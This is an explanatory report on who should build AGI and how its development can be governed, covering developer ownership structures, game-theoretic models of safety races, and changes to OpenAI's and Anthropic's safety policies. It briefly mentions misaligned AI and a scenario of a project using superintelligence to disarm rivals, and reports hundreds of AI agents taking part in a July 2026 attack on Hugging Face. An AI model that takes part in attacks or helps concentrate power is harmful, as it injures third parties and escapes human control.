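# Who should build artificial general intelligence, and can its development be governed?

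## What is an institutional home for AGI, and who is building it now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do. A handful of companies are trying to build it. People disagree about whether companies should, and other proposed builders include a national government and a consortium of states.

The institutional home of AGI is the organisation that develops it, together with its owners, funders, decision-makers and overseers. Much of the debate about institutional homes concerns governability, meaning how far people outside the development team can learn what the team is building, decide what it may build, and enforce that decision. Outsiders can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a regulator may know all about a risky project but lack the authority to stop it, or a parliament may ban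 something it cannot detect.

### What counts as AGI

Authors set different thresholds for AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "transformative AI", which he defines roughly by its effects, as AGI capable enough that full deployment could profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets the threshold by what the system can do. It must perform essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than the people who do them now. Forethought acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind.

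A system that could do most office work and most programming but couldn't install a kitchen might well count as AGI by Bostrom's standard. It would fail Forethought's test, which covers manual as well as mental tasks. A system that could do everything, but at twice the price of a human, would also fail. The difference could have legal consequences. Forethought has drafted a treaty for an international project whose interim founding rules would have to be replaced by a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. The five-year period might start years earlier if the committee used a less demanding standard.

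Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable models of the day.

Proposals for shared control tend to target either a model's weights, which are a file that can be stolen, or the compute, which at a frontier developer's scale means buildings full of specialised chips that are much harder to hide or move. Bostrom describes data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them a cryptographic signal. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give a part to each founding state, so that unlocking the model would require two-thirds of those states to act together, if engineers can make that work.

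### Why the home might matter more than usual

Outsiders may not be able to wait until AGI is on the market to judge it and correct its mistakes, as they can with most technologies. Bostrom warns that misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause an existential catastrophe, as could people misusing AI. He also warns of extreme concentrations of power, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check. A failure of that size could not be corrected afterward, so at least some of the safeguards have to work inside the developer, before release.

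The first project to build AGI might also gain an overwhelming lead over its rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the starkest form of this argument. It assumes that developers learn to make an AGI follow the aims they give it, and that by default the project's governing board chooses those aims. It then supposes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. AGI would soon give way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the project could pull so far ahead that no rival could resist it. Forethought suggests that the project might then, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. For a time, the people who controlled the project would decide what happened to everyone else, including whether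 to give power back.

Every step here is conditional, and Forethought presents the note as work in progress. The note also describes a future in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. The size of the first project's lead depends on how fast AI improves, how long that improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Meanwhile, other states could threaten war or withhold the equipment that chipmakers need.

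Forethought considers a private company the least likely builder of AGI to end up ruling the world, because the company's government has far more hard power, can monitor it and can step in. A government project has no more powerful domestic authority above it. Forethought still leans towards a government-led project in this scenario. It argues that company boards were not designed to govern political power, and that the state would probably take over a private project anyway, in haste and without involving other countries.

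The argument depends mostly on the intelligence explosion, which in turn depends on how much AI research AI systems can do. A large part of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The more of this work AI systems take over, the sooner each generation of models can help produce the next. Forethought mentions a hypothetical scenario in which algorithmic efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude within a year, which would let a developer reach the same performance with a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

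Even a much milder acceleration would strain public oversight, because officials need time to draft and test rules. Bostrom compares governing a fast transition to running a military campaign, which nobody can do by issuing regulations. The faster AI develops, he argues, the more depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions. The choice of institutional home helps determine who those people are. If progress is slow, legislators will have time to learn and the choice of home will matter less.

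### Four questions to put to any home

Who owns it, who decides, who can stop it, and who can see inside? The answers can point to four different groups.

A company can separate its owners' claim on the profits from their votes. In a company with 100 shares, for example, ten might carry ten votes each and the rest one. Whoever holds those ten shares owns a tenth of the company but has a majority of the votes, 100 out of 190. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk combined with his AI company xAI in 2026, uses the same ten-to-one ratio, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Before the company sold shares to the public, Musk controlled roughly 85% of the votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*.

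The power to stop a project matters most when someone other than the project's leader holds it. In a company, that is usually the board and whoever can replace the board. Shareholders who lack the votes may still be able to sue, as investors in Google and Facebook could in Delaware. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its shareholders have less ability to sue. Mint reports that shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock cannot bring suits, and that disputes must go to arbitration that rules out class actions. The host government can also intervene from outside the company. Bostrom points out that the United States could pass laws to block a product, or even to shut down work on more advanced models until developers met safety and security standards.

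A stock-market listing gives outsiders only a partial view of an AI company. It brings disclosure duties, extra scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, which Bostrom gives as reasons why several AI companies had stayed private up to 2025. But investors learn mostly about money and control. Reuters reported from excerpts of SpaceX's filing that capital spending in its AI business rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in a year. That figure gives a sense of how much compute the company is buying, but not of what its next model can do or how it behaved in testing.

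### The developers in late 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have the most unusual structures. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held 26% of the stock in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, which cannot appoint or replace directors. The Foundation's stock and its rights to further shares were together worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group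 that followed OpenAI's restructuring.

Two bodies share control of Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the seven founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Holders of ordinary shares have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

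Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its own models. Outside the United States, Alibaba, a Cayman Islands company with its main business in China, trains the Qwen models. As of 2025, its rules let a partnership of senior managers nominate a majority of the board.

| Developer | Legal form | Who owns it | Who decides | Who can stop it from within | Who can see inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
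| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Microsoft about 27%, the Foundation 26%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation, through the board it appoints | The Foundation | The board and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed | Founders, business partners, public and other investors | The trust, for most board seats; the founders, for general votes | The trust, by replacing directors | The board; investors, through public filings |
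| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's founders, through shares with extra votes | Alphabet's board and founders | The board; investors, through public filings |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Shareholders, including Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Zuckerberg | The board; investors, through public filings |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, including Musk | Musk | Musk | The board; investors, through public filings |
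| Alibaba | Listed Cayman Islands company | Shareholders | The managers' partnership, through its board nominations | The board | The board; investors, through public filings |

Two of these companies went public in 2026 without giving stock-market investors control. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic offered the public only one of its five classes of common stock. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) finds precedents for this design at Meta, SpaceX and the New York Times. OpenAI may also go public. It filed confidentially in June without settling on a date, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company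 advantages*.

In most rows, the people who can stop the work are the people who already direct it. OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions, though OpenAI is less of one than its formal structure suggests. When that structure took effect in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI said this was to avoid fragmented governance, and promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Even so, if the Foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule a board on which they also sit.

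All six developers are companies. Bostrom wrote in mid-2025 that, as far as the public knew, no national government or international body was operating a frontier project, and Forethought was still treating an international project as a proposal in January 2026. Bostrom's qualification matters because governments can keep large projects secret. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. An AGI project would probably be harder to hide because of the data centres it would need.

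### The proposed homes

The proposals overlap. A company with a special charter can also live under strict public rules, and a government can take control of a company through contracts, orders, vetoes or shares without taking it over, an arrangement known as soft nationalisation. In outline, the candidates are these:

- A company with a special charter: the developer writes a public purpose into its founding documents and may give a nonprofit or a trust power over its board.
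- Companies under public rules: private developers own and build the systems, and governments set the conditions for training and releasing them.
- Open global investment: Bostrom's proposal that companies build AGI under a government framework and sell their shares to investors worldwide.
- A government project: one state funds and directs the work, on the pattern of the Manhattan Project.
- A project shared by several states: governments pay for and oversee the work together, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory, or as they did in Intelsat, a satellite consortium that tied votes largely to investment.

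## Why would competition make a developer less careful?

A developer that takes its time over safety may lose to one that doesn't. If every developer cuts safety because its rivals might, they all end up running risks that none of them wanted, which is known as a race to the bottom. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a short mathematical model, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it.

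### A race between two teams

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the other teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

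A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who builds the AI when e = 0, but minds losing as much as it minds a disaster when e = 1. For a company, enmity could simply be the profit that goes to the other firm, rather than hatred.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. To win, the rival must be less safe than the leader by more than D. If the leader's safety level is s, winning is therefore worth at most s − D to the rival, because that is the rival's chance of avoiding a disaster. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival gains by undercutting the leader as long as

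s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

While the leader's safety is above D/e, the rival keeps cutting precautions to get ahead, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. Both stop when the leader's safety falls to D/e. The rival's safety is then D/e − D, or (1 − e)D/e, and the rival has nothing to gain from going lower. Their scores are equal, and the leader wins the tie. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

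Armstrong and colleagues give the same D/e for the leader but do not write out the rival's level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives both levels as the limiting case of a more general model.

If the gap is 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%, and the rival takes no precautions. With the same gap and e = 0.5, the leader stops at 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The rival could win only by dropping its safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Losing is already worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the rival doesn't drop that far. At e = 0.2 or below, the risk is zero. It is also zero for a team with no rival, which will win at any safety level and so has no reason to choose less than 1.

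That last zero depends on the generous assumptions that any team can make its system completely safe if it wants to, and that no team misjudges how safe its system is. A real developer with no rivals could still cause a disaster through overconfidence or ignorance. The 80% and the 60% measure only the risk from competition.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide how capable each team is. Every team draws a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, with all values equally likely. The larger μ is, the more skill counts relative to corner-cutting. The risk depends on how many teams there are and on what they know when they choose their safety levels. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

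| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk in all three rows. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But in the second row, extra teams can reduce the risk at other values of μ and e. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom beats four others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge as the best way to use the result.

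The more surprising finding is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly what it would gain from a small cut in safety, while for a team that knows nothing, the same cut has only a slight chance of deciding the race. Publishing every team's capabilities does the most harm when enmity is high. When enmity and μ are both low, publishing them can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

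### Luck, laggards and the price of compute

The result on information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to their model, so a team's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety, so these races are usually safer.

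Luck also changes the effect of information. Two teams that learn they are close will cut their precautions sharply, as in the 2013 model, while two that learn they are far apart will compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are close to decisive. In the example they plot, public information becomes more dangerous when decisiveness rises above about 6.

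Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, American estimates put it far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

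In the 2013 model, a wider gap between leader and laggard is always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where each state chooses between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until it understands the technology better. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits unless it catches up. A more hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader deploys without waiting, and closing the remaining gap then reduces the danger. They also find that making a risky technology safer can backfire, because rivals may start using versions they would otherwise have avoided.

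Some experimental evidence supports the worry that developers who fall behind will take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, in addition to participants' risk preferences. However, the risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it, whereas an AGI disaster would fall on everyone. A company also has lawyers and a board, which may or may not make it more cautious than a volunteer in an experiment.

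Cheaper compute can make a race between equally matched developers more dangerous, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). In the paper's model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance can make safety harder to achieve, and a parameter, θ, measures how much harder. Cheaper compute increases the danger when θ is above 1. For example, if performance grows with the square root of the compute used for it, and safety does the same at any given level of performance, doubling the compute used for both cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29% when θ is 2. The same doubling raises those odds by 19% when θ is 0.5. It would be hard to know whether θ is above 1 for AGI before anyone has built it.

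Jensen and colleagues also found that a big enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can do harm by making the race closer, and subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers safety overall. A government that wanted to back the most responsible company would therefore have to give it a large subsidy or risk making a disaster more likely.

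### Does safety slow a developer down?

The argument depends on the minus sign in c − s, which means that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. This is clearly true of some kinds of safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add two more examples in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: the cost of research into a system's social effects, and the revenue a careful company loses by deciding not to build certain products. *To regulate or not* (2019) builds the trade-off into its model in two ways, by making safe developers pay more and move more slowly.

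Some safety work also improves the product. Jensen and colleagues use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by making its system safe, and they allow it to be zero or negative. Their example is the driverless car, which few people will buy unless it is both capable and safe. An AI model that reliably follows its user's instructions is similar. The tax is more likely to be positive for work that customers never notice, such as testing whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon.

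Speed may also be dangerous even if nobody cuts the safety budget. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds safety effort constant and lets each company choose how much compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research longer to produce results before the most dangerous systems arrive. Gan models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

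The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set how strongly the companies respond to the prize so that they would race that fast. Only the 69 months and the 4% are results of the model, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

In the model, companies race for two reasons: each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each improves its odds of winning by speeding up. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for first place while leaving the other cause alone closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That falls to 69% if the chance is 25%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

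Forcing every company to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord to do little to slow development because it doesn't limit speed.

### Does only first place pay?

In the 2013 model, the race ends when someone builds the first AI. Askell and colleagues are less sure that being first is worth so much. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to decide. In some industries these advantages outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, developers gain less by rushing and cutting corners. Askell and colleagues say their own analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at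 least a moderate advantage.

They also point out that the race may have no finish line. Companies may keep trying to stay ahead of one another, as chipmakers do. Pressure on safety would continue as long as the companies stayed close, but no single release would decide everything. An intelligence explosion would bring back something like a finish line, since a small lead at the start could become a very large one.

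A smaller prize for coming first has the same effect as lower enmity. In the two-team example, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. But the teams act on the prize they expect, so developers who wrongly believed that the winner would take everything would cut just as many corners as developers who believed it correctly. This gives some practical importance to the argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook how much one side's racing makes its opponents race too.

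### Can rivals hold back without a contract?

People usually describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If they are right, only an enforceable agreement will help. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

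Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and argue that the dilemma changes once the danger is so high that a firm would rather stop than go on, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see at once when the other stops for good, either can then stop first without a contract, because it knows that its rival will choose to stop rather than race alone.

Getting both firms to stop depends on fast, reliable information and on trust. If news of a stop travels very slowly, it's possible that neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Even a short delay can have the same result if each firm thinks its rival may well be the sort that never stops. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt a firm to wait and see whether its rival stops first.

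Stopping is permanent in that model, which is unrealistic. A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose that racing at top speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms slowed to match it, they would give up about 5 percentage points of annual profit growth. Both would be better off slowing down if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than a 5% chance of disaster a year.

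Even when firms would all be better off holding back, each can still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and can hold back without outside help when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Holding back is easier when safety research moves quickly and when firms care more about future profits. It is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

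This is almost the reverse of the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information only helps them judge how far to undercut each other on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other over time, so each can reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. Companies that release model after model look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so the case for transparency is stronger than the 2013 model suggests, provided that outsiders can see what a company has built before it goes on sale.

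Rivals may also be able to make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees to stay out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No court is needed to enforce the pact, because both sides do better by keeping to it. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has an incentive to offer such a deal if the two are not too close in capability. Two closely matched companies would therefore be poor candidates.

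Most of these results concern two players. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if each can see all the others stop, which gets harder as the field grows. In Gan's three-company model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three.

### When does safety pay?

Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and market pressure penalize them for their failures. All three also act on AI companies, but more weakly.

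Markets reward safety when buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and care about the difference. Reputation also rewards safety when a company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. But few buyers can judge whether a complex AI model is safe, and its developers may not fully understand it either. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but waiting helps little if the first serious failure is irreversible. Many of the people an AI system might harm are also not its customers.

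Liability is meant to cover those people. It works when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. The company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $100 million, and it has reason to spend far too little on prevention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. But nobody, including insurers, can yet measure the risk well.

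These conditions also suggest when competition would improve safety. In a race to the top, developers try to outdo one another on safety because that wins them business. In the 2013 model, this would require safety to add to a team's score. Buyers would need a way to compare safety and a reason to pay for it, and they would have to make their judgment before one developer is too far ahead to care. A race to the top is therefore easiest to imagine for faults that hurt the customer, such as a model that leaks a firm's data or deletes its files. It is much harder to imagine for dangers to the public, unless regulators or insurers make developers pay for those dangers or make protection against them a condition of sale.

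Where safety isn't profitable by itself, companies can still cooperate on it while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this more likely: the companies trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they all lose a lot if nobody does, a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much, and a company that cheats doesn't gain much. A shared fear of disaster strengthens the third condition. Very rapid progress would undermine the last two, because a company that cheated might gain a lead that the others could never close. It would also leave companies little chance to punish a broken promise later.

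## Has competition changed safety decisions at AI companies?

Competition has shaped at least two written safety policies. OpenAI's policy lets it loosen safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without such safeguards, and Anthropic cited competition as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. It is harder to show that competition shortened safety tests or steered research away from difficult problems. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons while rivals kept launching models, which a simple theory of an AI race would not predict.

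Nobody can observe what these companies would have decided without rivals, so the best available substitute is to ask what a company with no competitors would probably have done with the same evidence and engineers. If it would have made the same choice, competition explains little. A company's own explanation helps, but it isn't neutral, because blaming rivals makes a weaker policy look forced and supports the company's request for rules that would bind those rivals too.

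### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. The framework has two thresholds. A model with a "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with only basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger and requires safeguards during development as well.

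The revision allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a type of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

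OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less good after a rival's release. If a free model already coaches novices through making a toxin, a refusal from ChatGPT protects fewer people because novices can use the other model.

That argument works best when the two models are close substitutes. If OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to use, loosening its safeguards adds to the danger. The argument also gets weaker as more companies use it. If five companies each make a change that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack, each can say its contribution is small, but together they add about five points.

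The requirement to stay ahead of the rival constrains OpenAI only weakly. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 51% and still meet the requirement. Preventing that would depend on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. An internal group of senior staff advises, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

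Rivals can also affect a release when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the internal group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's duty to acknowledge a change doesn't apply in this case, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. A company without rivals would have no use for such a clause, so competition explains why it exists. But the clause alone doesn't show that commercial pressure has weakened any safeguard. Its stated rationale is danger to the public, not market share.

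In the same document, OpenAI reserved the right to follow its competitors in lowering safety standards, but it also borrowed good practices from them. Meta's policy informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, and OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

### Did testing get shorter?

A few days before the new framework came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. Testers had months to assess GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay competitive.

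OpenAI's framework points to new methods for training models to reason as another cause. These methods had let the company improve its models more often and with less training, so it needed tests that could keep up. It relied on automated tests for every covered model and added slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, when its internal safety group asked for them.

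A company with no rivals would probably automate its tests too, because automation is cheaper, but it would have less reason to release models so often. Competition may therefore have shortened testing by making releases more frequent, even if nobody at OpenAI decided to care less about safety.

The number of days spent testing is also only a rough measure of its quality. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight that would take people weeks, but some dangers take time to find no matter how many computers a company has. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. So a short round of testing could miss something serious, but the reports don't show how often that happened.

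The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities that OpenAI tracks. Fortune reported critics' complaint that a mandatory test for disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI didn't link the change to its rivals, and having fewer mandatory tests would save a company time even if it had no competitors.

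### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model developed certain dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that one demanding standard for protecting model weights moved from the first category to the second, but that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The new policy also adds nonbinding public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

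In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had said that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

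Anthropic was more direct, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. GovAI reports that the company also argued that it might fall behind if it alone kept certain commitments, and that this would be bad for safety.

A company without rivals would have had the same trouble interpreting its tests and stopping foreign spies, but it could have waited, for years if necessary. Anthropic expected to struggle to meet its old standards because of these technical problems, but competition explains much better than they do why it changed its promise instead of accepting a long pause. The change is the strongest evidence in the public record that competition affected a safety decision.

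But the promise had always been conditional. Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, and earlier versions said it might weaken key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. Many people outside the company had understood the promise as firmer. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. He thinks blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but doesn't seem wrong.

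Anthropic also changed the policy before its most expensive parts applied. It had adopted its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, and had left the higher levels largely undefined. The revision therefore removed no protections from existing models, but it gave rivals less reason to expect that Anthropic would stop if development became dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, whether the others hold back can depend on that expectation.

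The older policy had some success in prompting a race to the top. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies introduced filters like its own to block requests for help with biological weapons. Laws in California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks. The practices that spread did not require companies to stop work on their next models.

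### What safety research do companies choose?

Companies rarely announce the research they decided not to fund, so one way to look for gaps is to count the papers they publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on three subjects: models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, the safety of many AI systems acting together, and systems designed from the start to be safe. It concluded that companies were unlikely to gain much stronger incentives to work on these subjects.

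Research on learning from human feedback, by contrast, also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. That pattern fits the idea that companies prefer safety research that improves their products. The neglect of safety research on groups of AI systems looks especially unfortunate after hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

But a count of papers can't show what companies study in private, and it soon goes out of date. Anthropic has since published prominent work on models trained to misbehave. Some gaps also have nothing to do with competition. For example, OpenAI says in its framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting.

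How a company allocates compute is a more direct measure of its priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share of total compute would have shrunk as the company acquired more. If total compute tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two.

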